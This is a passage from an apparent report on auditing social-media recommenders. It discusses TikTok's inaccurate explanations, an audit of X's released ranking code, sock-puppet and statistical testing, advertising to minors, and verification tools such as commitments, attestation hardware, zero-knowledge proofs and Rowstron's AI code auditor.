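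Testing descriptions is also limited because an operator that accurately describes a harmful system would pass every test. Meßmer and Degeling therefore start from possible harms. They would turn a broad risk, such as damage to mental well-being, into a scenario that specifies the victim, the harm and the part of the platform involved. One example is a young adult in a crisis whose timeline fills with posts about self-harm. An auditor then chooses measurements for that scenario and reports them in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The two approaches need many of the same tools, and a thorough audit would use both.

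### TikTok's explanations of its recommendations

TikTok tells users why it recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested whether those explanations were true. They ran sock-puppet accounts, automated accounts that imitate users, and collected the recommended videos along with any explanations TikTok gave. Some accounts only watched videos, while others also liked them, shared them or followed their creators. The researchers compared each explanation with the video's public details and the account's recorded behaviour.

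Sock puppets suit this question because the researchers know everything an account has done, whereas a real user might have forgotten a comment from last year. One account in the study had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of all the videos it recommended to that account.

That explanation is false however the recommender works, but the study doesn't establish why TikTok got it wrong. The recommender may have had wrong information about the account, or it may have worked properly while a separate program attached the wrong reason. Either way, the explanation misleads the user. Someone who wanted fewer videos of that kind might decide to stop commenting, which can't help a person who never comments.

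Mousavi and colleagues also found that TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country. A reason like this is hard to refute unless TikTok defines "popular". It can also be true but leave out what mattered most, for example that the user watched three similar videos to the end. The researchers therefore assessed how complete the explanations were as well as how accurate.

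Solarova and colleagues cite the 34% figure as a warning about circular checks in DSA audits. A false explanation can pass if an auditor confirms only that TikTok explains its recommendations and that the explanations match its internal documents. Testing one account with a known history would have exposed the false explanation in this case.

### An audit of X's published code

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much more of its recommender than any other major platform, although the DSA doesn't require it to publish code. When X first released code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said that anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer's audit, published in November 2026, is the most careful check of how well outsiders can do that with such a release.

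They studied the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines of code. Reading it all would be impractical, and even a complete reading would miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. So they listed the components that X had described as active or new, then started with the code that assembles the "For You" feed and traced every signal it uses back to its source. Each trace ended either inside the release or at something X had left out.

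#### Following one post

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the method with a reply by a user who has paid for a blue checkmark and whom the viewer doesn't follow. The reply is one of about 1,700 candidate posts that X gathers for the viewer's feed. The code discards it if it is more than 48 hours old, a duplicate or something the viewer has already seen. The code then fetches information about the author and the post from services that aren't part of the released code.

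A ranking model called Navi, which is also outside the release, predicts the probability of each of 15 reactions, such as a like or a repost. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. That leaves about 56% of the original score, if X uses the published default values. Further filters may remove the post if Grok, X's large language model, has labelled it as spam, gore, violence or adult content.

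Bekavac and Mayer sort the components into four classes:

- **Fully inspectable:** the release contains the rule and its numbers, as with the 48-hour limit.
- **Parameter-dependent:** the rule is in the release, but X can set the numbers elsewhere. The factor of 0.75 is an example.
- **Interface only:** the code calls an outside model or service, so an auditor can see what comes back but not how it was produced. Grok's labels are in this class.
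- **Opaque:** the release contains only a name. For example, it refers to a table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into users' feeds, but has nothing on how X selects them.

#### Code that never runs

Following a trail through the released code can also lead to parts that X no longer uses. The 2025 update rebuilt the "For You" feed but left three older pipelines in the release. Bekavac and Mayer checked whether the current feed could reach each piece of code, and set aside what it couldn't. The unused files referred to 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define, all of which appear in a version from July 2023.

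This check prevented some serious mistakes. The leftover code included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links, but the release contains no evidence that those filters still run. An auditor who only searched the code for interesting words could have reported that X suppresses its competitors and hides the settings.

The version of the code also matters. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for those who didn't. The 2025 code no longer applies these boosts, but the author's checkmark is now one of the inputs to Navi, which may raise or lower a post's score because of it. The claim that X quadruples the reach of paying users is therefore outdated, and the 2023 boost applied to scores rather than reach. The 2025 code doesn't establish that paying has stopped affecting ranking.

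#### The 13 dead ends

After removing the unused code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the running system depends on something missing from the release:

| Missing from the release | Question it leaves open | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Navi, the main ranking model | How does it score posts, and how much do checkmarks count? | Interface only |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | Does it rank posts, and how? | Interface only |
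| Services that supply interest-similarity scores | How do a viewer's interests affect ranking? | Interface only |
| Settings and data for account reputation scores | How does reputation enter ranking? | Parameter-dependent |
| The model and prompts behind Grok's labels | How does Grok judge a post? | Interface only |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | What are all the labels, including the political ones? | Opaque |
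| Identifiers of Grok's topic categories | Which topic does each score refer to? | Interface only |
| The source of the "evergreen" table | What makes a post evergreen? | Opaque |
| The process that fills the evergreen video index | Which old videos can X bring back? | Interface only |
| The source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | How does X assign them? | Opaque |
| The product behind the video carousel | How does X choose and rank these videos? | Opaque |
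| Live values of the 30 ranking weights | Which reactions does X reward? | Parameter-dependent |
| On/off switches for several components | Which of them are running? | Parameter-dependent |

Ten of the 13 are in the two classes that are hardest to inspect. The missing weights alone make it impossible to predict a feed from this release. All 30 weights default to zero, so with the published values every post would score zero before any later adjustment, and the ranking would be meaningless.

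One of X's statements could be partly tested. The code includes a Grok label for a post's political leaning, which X's comment in the code says "does not affect the recommendations". Bekavac and Mayer found that no filter, score or model input in the release uses the label, so the statement held for the published code. The code can also log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer receives, with the viewer's user ID, but this logging is off by default. The published code doesn't show whether X has turned the logging on or whether an unpublished service uses the label.

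These findings are strong evidence about the release, because each one refers to an archived version that anyone can check. They are weaker evidence about what X's users saw, because the researchers can't tell which settings X used and the findings don't show that X runs the published code. The list of dead ends turns a general complaint about secrecy into specific requests. Bekavac and Mayer would ask X for its live settings, a list of the pipelines in use, and Grok's prompts and error rates. They would also ask for the labels Grok has already given, since it might label the same post differently if an auditor ran it again.

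### What X has published since

X had already replaced that code when the audit came out. In January 2026 it published a rewritten version in a separate repository. Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse the new repository because they had begun before it appeared and X's help pages still referred to the old one. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Musk had promised to release all the code that determines which posts and advertisements users see, with monthly updates and notes on what had changed. He conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" but argued people could at least watch X improve it.

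The new system relies far more on a single trained model. In its notes on the code, X wrote that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. A model based on Grok looks at what a user has liked, answered and shared, and predicts how the user will react to each candidate post. The final score is still a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

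Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* reports criticism from three researchers. John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and said it gave only a pretence of transparency. X had withheld the weights for security reasons. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of the surrounding code.

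Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, argued in the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that preferences once visible in the code are now in the model, which has learned that anger gets reactions and therefore favours right-wing populists. This is plausible, but the release can't confirm it. To test it, someone would have to measure which posts the model promotes.

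X has since met some of these objections. In May, X (2026) added a small pre-trained version of the model and a program that runs the retrieval and ranking stages together. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like") (Antipov, 2026) reports that X published its working weights and the code for its visibility filters on 13 August. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X also began to let people who had posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing any labels on their account or posts. If the file shows no restriction, a tester can check whether that is accurate by seeing if the user's posts reach about as many people as similar unrestricted posts.

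The published weights still don't determine what people see. In December 2026 the commentator Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, gave the weight for a like as 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" as −55.72. If the model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of "not interested", those two reactions contribute:

0.10 × 0.708 − 0.01 × 55.72 = 0.071 − 0.557 = −0.486

The small chance of a bad reaction easily outweighs the larger chance of a like. If the model had predicted 0.1% instead of 1%, the total would be slightly positive. An outsider who knows both weights but not the model's predictions can't tell which case applies to a given post.

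Mick's reading is the work of one person using an AI model, but the numbers also illustrate how quickly a finding can become outdated. By Mick's account, the penalty for "not interested" rose 29% between August and December, from 43.2 to 55.72. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* had made the same point about the 2023 weights, saying they would stay useful only if the company kept them up to date. The December code was also missing a switch that affects ranking, so at least one part of the system still could not be checked.

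### What documents, code and behaviour can show

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the operator has promised and how it defines its terms | Whether the system keeps the promise |
| Code | Which rules and inputs exist | How strongly they act without the live settings and models |
| Behaviour | What particular accounts received | Why they received it |

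A platform might say that it doesn't demote posts about a strike. Its internal guidelines might define demotion as a deliberate rule against a topic, and inspectors might find no such rule in the code. Testers might still find that strike posts appear less often than expected, because the ranking model has learned that people seldom click on them. The platform's statement would then be true by its own definition but false as most users would probably understand it. A tester needs the guidelines to notice that the definitions differ, and behavioural tests to find out whether the difference affects what users see.

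Researchers can also gather behavioural evidence without the platform's cooperation. Because users of X can choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could run an experiment without the company. They switched the algorithm on for some users of the chronological feed and off for some users of the algorithmic one. Such an experiment can measure how the whole algorithm affects people, but it can't isolate the effect of checkmarks or any other single input. For that, Bekavac and Mayer suggest giving the ranking model matched posts with and without the checkmark, which would require access to the model.

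### A behavioural test worked through

To test the statement about strike posts, a researcher could set up pairs of accounts that follow the same people, with one account in each pair set to the chronological feed and the other to the ranked feed. The researcher would count only posts from followed accounts, so that both feeds select from the same posts. If the platform doesn't demote the topic, strike posts shouldn't make up a noticeably smaller share of the ranked feeds than of the chronological ones.

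Suppose they fill 12% of the chronological feeds and 10% of the ranked ones. With 1,000 posts in each set, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.11 × 0.89 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

Here 0.11 is the average of the two shares. The gap of 2 points is about 1.4 standard errors. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence of demotion. With 10,000 posts in each set, the standard error falls to 0.44 points and the same gap is 4.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tests.

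Finding no significant difference in the smaller test wouldn't clear the platform either. If the true gap were 2 points, a test with 1,000 posts per set would be too small to detect it reliably, and would miss it about 70% of the time at the usual cut-off of two standard errors.

These calculations assume that every post is an independent piece of evidence, which is wrong for posts in the same feed. An account that follows several trade unionists will see many strike posts, and one that follows chefs will see few. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

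design effect = 1 + (posts per account − 1) × correlation within an account

Suppose the 10,000 posts in each set come from 100 accounts with 100 posts each, and the correlation is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The standard error grows by a factor of about 2.4, the square root of the design effect, and the gap shrinks from 4.5 standard errors to 1.9. If the same number of posts came from 1,000 accounts with ten posts each, the gap would still be 3.8 standard errors. Adding accounts is therefore usually better than scrolling further in existing ones. Comparing the two accounts within each pair would also remove some of the variation, since both follow the same people.

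Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the platform has a rule against the topic. The researcher could compare strike posts with posts on other subjects that get similar numbers of likes and replies. If those posts fall by the same amount, ordinary ranking by popularity is the more likely cause.

#### Why results don't last

Real feeds are messier than this example. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies of what shapes TikTok's recommendations. This took about nine person-months, partly because the website had changed so much that parts of the old code and method no longer worked.

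The researchers ran accounts in pairs. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. To measure noise, they first ran pairs that behaved identically and recorded how much the two feeds differed. Then they changed one thing at a time, such as the country or how long the account watched certain videos. A tester who skips the identical pairs could easily mistake the ordinary differences between two feeds for an effect.

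An earlier study found that following a creator had the strongest influence on TikTok's recommendations. In early 2025, more than three and a half years later, Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time mattered most. TikTok may have changed, but they also found a flaw in the comparison. They requested their accounts' data from TikTok under EU privacy law, and the records suggested that the recommender might not have counted some of the likes and follows. Following also didn't seem to work on the website, even for ordinary accounts.

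Their conclusions also changed with the measure they chose and with small differences in how the accounts behaved. This is a good reason to set the prediction and the measure in advance, and to run repeated tests rather than a single one. It doesn't make TikTok's explanation about comments more credible, because a claim about an account's own history doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

### Advertising to minors on TikTok

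In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) tested the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. They used three pairs of accounts, each simulating a minor and an adult with the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. An AI model that can interpret images and text classified the videos, and 1,346 of them (19%) contained some kind of advertising.

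The researchers distinguished three kinds of advertisement. Formal advertisements are posts that someone pays TikTok to distribute. Disclosed advertisements are posts that a brand or influencer has labelled as commercial, without paying TikTok. Undisclosed advertisements are commercial posts that lack this label. To detect profiling, they measured how often the subject of each kind of advertisement matched the account's interests.

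TikTok showed minors fewer formal advertisements than adults, and those advertisements had no detectable link to the minors' interests. The prediction based on the DSA's ban therefore held. But disclosed and undisclosed advertisements did match the minors' interests. The link was five to eight times stronger than for formal advertisements shown to adults, and it was strongest for undisclosed advertisements.

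This doesn't mean TikTok broke the ban, because the DSA defines an advertisement by payment to the platform. If a company pays only the influencer to praise a pair of football boots, the video falls outside that definition, and TikTok's recommender treats it like any other football video. In this test, TikTok met its duty for formal advertisements, but a parent would be wrong to conclude that it doesn't target children with commercial content.

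Three pairs of accounts is a small sample. Each account contributed nearly 1,200 videos on average, but as the strike example shows, many videos from one account provide much less evidence than the same number spread over many accounts. The AI model may also have misclassified some posts, and undisclosed advertising is the hardest kind to recognise because it has no label. Accounts that pose as minors also can't show what happens to a 15-year-old who registers as 19. The difference between formal and other advertising is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but the "five to eight times" figure needs to be tested again with more accounts and other interests.

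Solarova and colleagues want the EU to extend both the definition of advertising and the ban on profiling minors to influencer and brand promotion. Other EU law already prohibits hidden advertising, but it doesn't specifically require platforms to find it or to stop their recommenders from targeting it at minors. In the study, six researchers' accounts and an existing AI model were enough to find many posts whose makers conceal their purpose, which partly answers the objection platforms could raise that they can't exclude such posts. Before making this a legal duty, the EU would need to know how often such a model wrongly flags a teenager's enthusiastic, unpaid review as an advertisement.

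## Proving that the system examined is the system in use

The system an auditor examines may differ from the one users get, even without bad faith, because platforms often retrain their models and run several versions side by side to see which works best. Even when a platform publishes its code, as X has, outsiders can't tell whether the platform runs it. Safeguards range from having an inspector install the software to mathematical proofs that let anyone check a computation without seeing its inputs.

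### Building the live version from reviewed code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the file that a phone or server runs. If an inspector reviews the code, compiles it and installs the result, users get what the inspector reviewed. A second inspector can repeat the work and compare the two files if the build process always gives exactly the same output.

In 2024, TikTok told Maryland legislators that the US software company Oracle would inspect all source code entering the secure environment for US users' data and recommendations, and that code that hadn't passed review would not run there. It said Oracle would also compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. In February 2025, TikTok (2025) wrote that Oracle and a group of independent security inspectors had access to its full source code, including the recommendation algorithms.

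Oracle's present role is less clear. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American owners took over the US version of TikTok, after Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to divest it or face a ban. Fortune (2026) thought the deal closely resembled a plan that ByteDance had proposed years earlier, but the wording on code review had changed. According to Silver Lake's press release announcing the venture, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture itself reviews and validates source code, "assisted by" Oracle. The release does not mention Oracle compiling the app. Oracle now helps inspect a company that it owns 15% of and whose board includes an Oracle executive. It also keeps the US data and the recommendation algorithm in its cloud.

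Outsiders know little about how the review works. In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked Oracle whether its employees would review source code at all, and complained that the company had refused repeated requests to brief his staff. In a letter to the joint venture on the same day, Markey cited a Justice Department official's 2024 declaration, according to which TikTok had about two billion lines of code and Oracle estimated that a review would take three years. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, so software would have to do most of the reading. Reviewers also have to trade thoroughness against speed, because an urgent security fix can't protect anyone until they approve it.

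The US government has relied on the venture's own account of some of its safeguards. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that a ban on TikTok on federal devices no longer applied. The opinion based this mainly on who controls the venture, but it took its description of the safeguards, including the retraining of the algorithm, from a letter by the venture's general counsel. It doesn't mention Oracle reviewing code.

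Even a complete code review would miss much of what determines a feed. A recommender's behaviour depends heavily on the weights it acquires in training, and retraining changes those weights without changing the code. An inspector therefore also needs a way to confirm that the weights examined are the ones in use.

### Publishing a commitment

A commitment is a published digital fingerprint of a file. To make one, a platform runs its model file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight in the model produces a completely different number, and finding another file with the same number is practically impossible. The platform can add random data to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can work out the contents by testing guesses against the fingerprint.

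Suppose a platform publishes the fingerprint of its model on 1 March and an auditor receives the model in June. If the auditor computes the same fingerprint, the file is the one the platform committed to in March. The commitment should also cover the settings, because a platform can change its feeds without changing the model, by altering how much a like counts.

This works even for a platform that retrains every day. The platform would publish 365 fingerprints a year. An auditor could not examine that many models, but could choose ten dates at random after the year ended. The platform would have to hand over the models for those dates, and it could no longer change them. Publishing a fingerprint costs almost nothing and reveals no trade secrets, so very large platforms seem to have no good reason not to do it.

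A commitment still doesn't show that the platform's servers run the file. The auditor needs evidence of that from the servers themselves or from the results they produce.

### Hardware that attests what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can show which program it ran. When the program starts, the processor computes the program's fingerprint and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An auditor could examine a recommender and record its fingerprint, and anyone could later check whether a live machine had signed the same fingerprint.

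The processor fingerprints only what is in memory when the program starts. If the program loads its model or settings later, it has to fingerprint those as well and include them in what it signs. A signature from one machine is also not evidence about the thousands of others a large platform uses. To cover them all, the platform could attach a signature to every feed, and the app on a user's phone could check it automatically.

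This safeguard requires less trust in the operator but more in the chip's maker, which must design the hardware well and keep its signing keys secret. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) notes that such environments remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing or power use. That risk seems acceptable for most audits of recommenders, since the alternative is usually to take the operator's word.

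### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The operator first turns the computation into a large grid of numbers connected by equations. For example, suppose one step divides 17 by 5 and rounds the answer to the nearest whole number. To check a claimed answer *b* for *a* divided by *c*, the proof system uses this rule:

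2a + c = 2bc + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

With a = 17 and c = 5, the left side is 39. If the operator claims that b = 3, then 2bc is 30 and r is 9, which is allowed because it is less than 10. An answer of 4 would require r to be −1, and an answer of 2 would require it to be 19, so only 3 passes. A training run contains a huge number of such steps, and the proof lets a checker confirm that all the equations hold without seeing the numbers.

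*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAudit, an early system for auditing neural networks with zero-knowledge proofs. ZKAudit rounds to the nearest number. Earlier work rounded down at each step, which takes less computation but is too crude for training, where each update changes a weight only slightly. Rounding to the nearest number raised the accuracy of three image-recognition models by about 10 to 11 percentage points.

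#### How ZKAudit works

1. **Commit to the data.** The company publishes a fingerprint of every training example.
2. **Fix the order.** Public random numbers determine the order in which the model sees the examples, so the company can't choose an order that suits it.
3. **Prove the training.** The company trains the model in small batches. For each batch, it proves that it calculated the model's predictions, the errors and the new weights correctly.
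4. **Commit to the weights.** It publishes the proofs and a fingerprint of the finished model.
5. **Receive a question.** An auditor sends a question in the form of a function, a precise calculation on the data, the weights or both.
6. **Prove the answer.** The company runs the calculation privately and publishes the result with a proof. The proof includes the fingerprint of the weights, which ties the answer to the model from step 4.

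The auditor doesn't have to be present while the company does this, and anyone can check the proofs later. The version that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested relies on a one-time setup by more than 75 participants, but it is secure if even one of them was honest.

#### What it cost

The tests used a small film recommender trained on 900,188 ratings by 6,040 people, and models that classified photographs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the costs from the price of renting cloud computers:

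| Question | Work to prove | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does a film appear lower than the recommender's scores imply? (within 5 percentage points) | 600 sampled scores | $0.42 |
| The same question, within 1 point | 14,979 sampled scores | $10.59 |
| Does the training set contain a copyright holder's picture? | Comparison with 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change with different inputs or settings? | Two complete training runs | $8,456 |

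The sample sizes in the first two rows follow from a standard formula, the Hoeffding bound. For 90% confidence, it requires:

samples = ln(2 ÷ 0.1) ÷ (2 × error²)

An error of 0.05 requires 600 samples and an error of 0.01 requires 14,979, so making the answer five times as precise takes about 25 times as many samples. The bound is cautious, because the actual errors in the tests were 1.1 and 0.1 points.

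Checking a proof takes far less time than making one. For the most precise image model, proving one training step on one photograph took 328 seconds, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. A regulator could check an operator's proofs on an ordinary computer, and the operator would pay for nearly all the computing.

The figure of about $10 covers only one question about a model whose training the company has already proved. The $8,456 audit required two training runs, so proving one run must cost about $4,200. The recommender was also tiny, with about one million weights, judging from the sizes of its layers.

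If a platform's 45 million users each watched 100 videos a day, they would generate 4.5 billion viewing records, about 5,000 times the number of ratings in the test. At the same cost per record, proving one day's training would cost $21 million, even with a model as small as the film recommender.

That estimate uses 2024 prices, and the technology was improving fast. ZKAudit was at least 95 times faster for a single photograph than the best earlier methods would have been. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues expected another technique, which combines the proofs of repeated steps, to cut costs by a factor of ten or more. Other projects, such as EZKL, focus on verifying a model's outputs rather than its training. This approach is more promising for a recommender that learns from billions of new records a day, because an auditor can check a sample of outputs.

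ZKAudit has other limits. It reveals the model's architecture, although not its weights. It proves that the company trained on the data it committed to, but not that the data is genuine or free of tampering. On its own, it also doesn't connect the model to the live service. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that an audit of Twitter would need further proofs that the system had fetched the right posts and prepared them correctly before the model scored them.

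### Checking a random sample of decisions

An auditor can check whether a platform uses the audited model by verifying a random sample of its decisions. Suppose the platform logs a commitment to each decision's input, output and model version. The auditor later draws 300 decisions at random. For each one, the platform has to show that the committed model gives the recorded result, either with a zero-knowledge proof or by letting the auditor rerun the model.

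If 1% of all decisions came from a different model, each check would have a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks catch at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.049 = 0.951, or about 95%

A sample of 300 decisions works for a platform that makes a million decisions a day and for one that makes ten billion, because the total hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300. At ZKAudit's price of about 0.07 cents per sampled score, proofs for 300 decisions by its small recommender would cost about 21 cents.

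If only 0.1% of decisions came from a model other than the one examined, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of catching one, and the auditor would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. This matters when the other model serves a small group. If a country has 0.1% of a platform's users, a sample of 300 decisions from the whole platform would include less than one from that country on average. An auditor worried about that country should draw 300 decisions from it alone.

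The auditor should compare the exact scores that the recommender gives to videos, because two different models will rarely share them. Two models may still pick the same top video nine times out of ten. If the auditor compared only the top video, a different model behind 1% of decisions would show up in 0.1% of them, and the chance of catching it would fall to 26%. The comparison should allow for tiny differences in scores, because the same model can give very slightly different numbers on different chips.

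The sample is reliable only if the log is accurate. Testers can check this by recording what test accounts saw and confirming that the log contains the same entries. The platform must also commit to every model it uses, including those in short experiments, or the auditor will find mismatches with innocent explanations. If 300 checks find no mismatch, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of decisions came from another system. That would be below the 5% limit on errors that EY applied in its audit of Google.

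### An AI auditor for private code

Zero-knowledge proofs suit questions that an auditor can write as an exact calculation. A question such as "Does the ranking code use people's contact lists?" is harder to express that way, because someone has to read the code and understand what it does. Rowstron, who works at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, designed Agentic Witnessing for such questions. In this system, an AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment reads private code and answers yes-or-no questions about it.

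Suppose a regulator wants to question a platform about its recommender:

1. The platform takes a fingerprint of every file and signs the list, so it can't change a file during the audit without the auditor noticing.
2. The hardware attests that it is running the published auditor program. Both sides can inspect that program and check the attestation.
3. An AI agent working for the regulator breaks a broad question into narrow ones.
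4. The auditor lists, searches and reads the platform's files, then answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
5. The regulator receives a signed answer. The platform receives an encrypted record of what the auditor read and how it reached its conclusion.

The auditor and the platform also keep a running fingerprint of their exchanges. Each new fingerprint combines the previous one with the latest request and reply:

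new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, request, reply)

Changing an early exchange would alter every later fingerprint, so neither side can quietly rewrite the record.

The four possible answers also limit how much the regulator can learn about the code. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit security key. Four sessions could reveal 320 bits, so a platform would want a limit on the total across sessions.

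#### How well it worked

Rowstron tested the system on the public code of 21 computer-science projects, treating the code as private. An AI agent acted as the regulator and had each project's research paper. It asked whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the results came from the code. It also asked three questions about the quality of the code. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

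On the first question, the system returned "yes" for 18 projects, "partial" for two and "no" for one. Rowstron checked the unexpected answers, and they seemed correct. When he gave the agent a randomly chosen wrong paper for each project, the system returned "no" to both questions about the paper in all 21 cases. This is good evidence that the system can tell matching code from unrelated code, but an operator's misleading description is more likely to be wrong in one detail than in everything.

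A more relevant result came from Rowstron's audit of his own draft. The draft described limits on the number of questions, but he hadn't yet written the code for them. The system reported that the code only partly matched the draft and identified the missing limits. An auditor comparing a platform's description with its code would look for this kind of gap.

The other three questions were less reliable. They asked whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The answers should not depend on which paper the agent has, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed when Rowstron swapped the papers. He puts the share at less than 20%, which is right only if one also counts the answers that were supposed to change. A regulator could ask such questions several times and treat changing answers as inconclusive.

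Rowstron also checked the results with Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the code. Its results differed from 11 of the 105 answers, none of them about whether the code matched the paper. But both systems used Google's Gemini models, and the tool had access to the answers it was checking, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a review by human programmers would be.

#### What both sides must trust

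- **The hardware.** The test computer had no suitable protected processor, so Rowstron only simulated one. The experiments tested the AI auditor's answers but not the security of the hardware.
- **The AI model.** A signature proves that the auditor gave an answer, not that the answer is right. The auditor has to read whatever the files contain, and their text may influence its judgement. Rowstron's safeguard is the signed record of everything it read, which a court could examine later.
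- **The model's provider.** The tests sent parts of the code to Google's model outside the protected environment. This keeps the code from the regulator but not from Google. A small model could run entirely inside the protected hardware, although it would be less capable, and Rowstron expects providers to offer large models on protected chips soon.
- **The files.** The fingerprints show that the code stayed the same during the audit. They don't show that the platform handed over all of it, or that its servers run it.

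To verify which code is deployed, an inspector could build the live version, or hardware could attest to it. If the deployed code's fingerprints match those in the AI auditor's record, the regulator knows that its questions were about the system in use.

Regulators would also need the reasons behind the answers. Under Rowstron's design, the person asking never gets an explanation, and only the platform can open the full record. That protects trade secrets, but a regulator can hardly fine a company just because a machine returned "false". A law could let the regulator demand the record when an answer suggests a breach.

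### When a harmful model passes

These safeguards can all work while the system does harm. ZKAudit's first test, for example, checks whether an item appears lower than the recommender's scores imply. If a model has learned to give low scores to posts about a strike, those posts will appear where their scores put them, and the platform will pass. Likewise, a video app could prove that every feed came from the audited model while that model kept recommending videos about self-harm.

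The result also depends on someone asking the right question. If the Dutch tax authority had removed nationality from its childcare-benefits model, it could have proved that nationality was gone while still using another input that closely tracked it, such as country of birth. No question about the model's code or weights would have uncovered the repayment rule that put so many families in debt.

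## Expert review and inspection by public bodies

Someone has to choose which questions to answer with a proof or an AI auditor, and then judge whether the answers are acceptable. That examiner may be a specialist firm or non-profit, a government body, or an independent expert such as a university researcher. These examiners differ most in what they can do when an operator refuses to cooperate.

| Examiner | Powers | Access | Skills | Incentives |
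|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist firms and non-profits | Usually only those in their agreement with the operator | As deep as the operator allows, sometimes close to that of its own staff | Often the strongest on the technology | Keep the operator's cooperation and a good reputation; firms also want the next contract |
| Government bodies | Can often compel evidence; some can impose fines | A legal right to records, and sometimes to premises | Strong on law and investigation, often short of engineers | Serve the public, but also avoid embarrassing ministers or losing in court |
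| Independent experts | Mostly advice | What an authority or operator gives them, plus what they can test from outside | Deep knowledge of a narrow field | Standing among colleagues; some also rely on companies for data or grants |

The accounting firms that audit very large platforms are an unusual case because the platform hires them but the DSA gives them a right of access.

### Expert review in Canada

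Canadian federal departments need an expert review of any automated decision system at impact level II or above. The department that wants the system also picks the reviewers, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Before the June 2025 amendments, the directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set these minimums:

| Impact level | Reviewers | Who could review |
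|---|---|---|
| I | None | |
| II and III | At least one | A government expert (federal, provincial, territorial or municipal), a university academic, a researcher at a relevant non-governmental organisation, a specialist contractor, or an advisory board named by the Secretariat |
| IV | At least two | The same, except that government experts had to come from the National Research Council, Statistics Canada or the country's signals intelligence agency |

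The department had to publish the review or a plain-language summary of it before putting the system into use. It could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Requiring the review before launch makes sense for a government, because people who depend on a benefit can't switch to another provider if an expert finds a fault later.

The directive's requirement to consult an expert is fairly easy to meet. The AI assistant for old pay cases, which its department placed in level II, needed only one reviewer, who could have been an official from another department. Departments did not have to take the reviewer's advice, and a department that published only a summary of the review could leave out the most awkward criticism.

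A department can sometimes avoid expert review because good safeguards earn a discount on a project's risk score. For example, the discount would move a project with 49 risk points from level II (29%) to level I (24.6%), where no expert review is required.

Little public evidence shows how well departments comply. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, lists peer review and the timing of the impact assessments' release among the directive's "challenges & risks". The government doesn't appear to publish how many systems needed a review and how many got one.

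An outsider could roughly count the missing reviews by comparing the published impact assessments at level II and above with the published reviews. Some of these would be for systems that haven't launched yet, and the rest would probably be breaches. But the count would leave out any system whose department never did an assessment, and those departments are the most likely to have skipped the review too.

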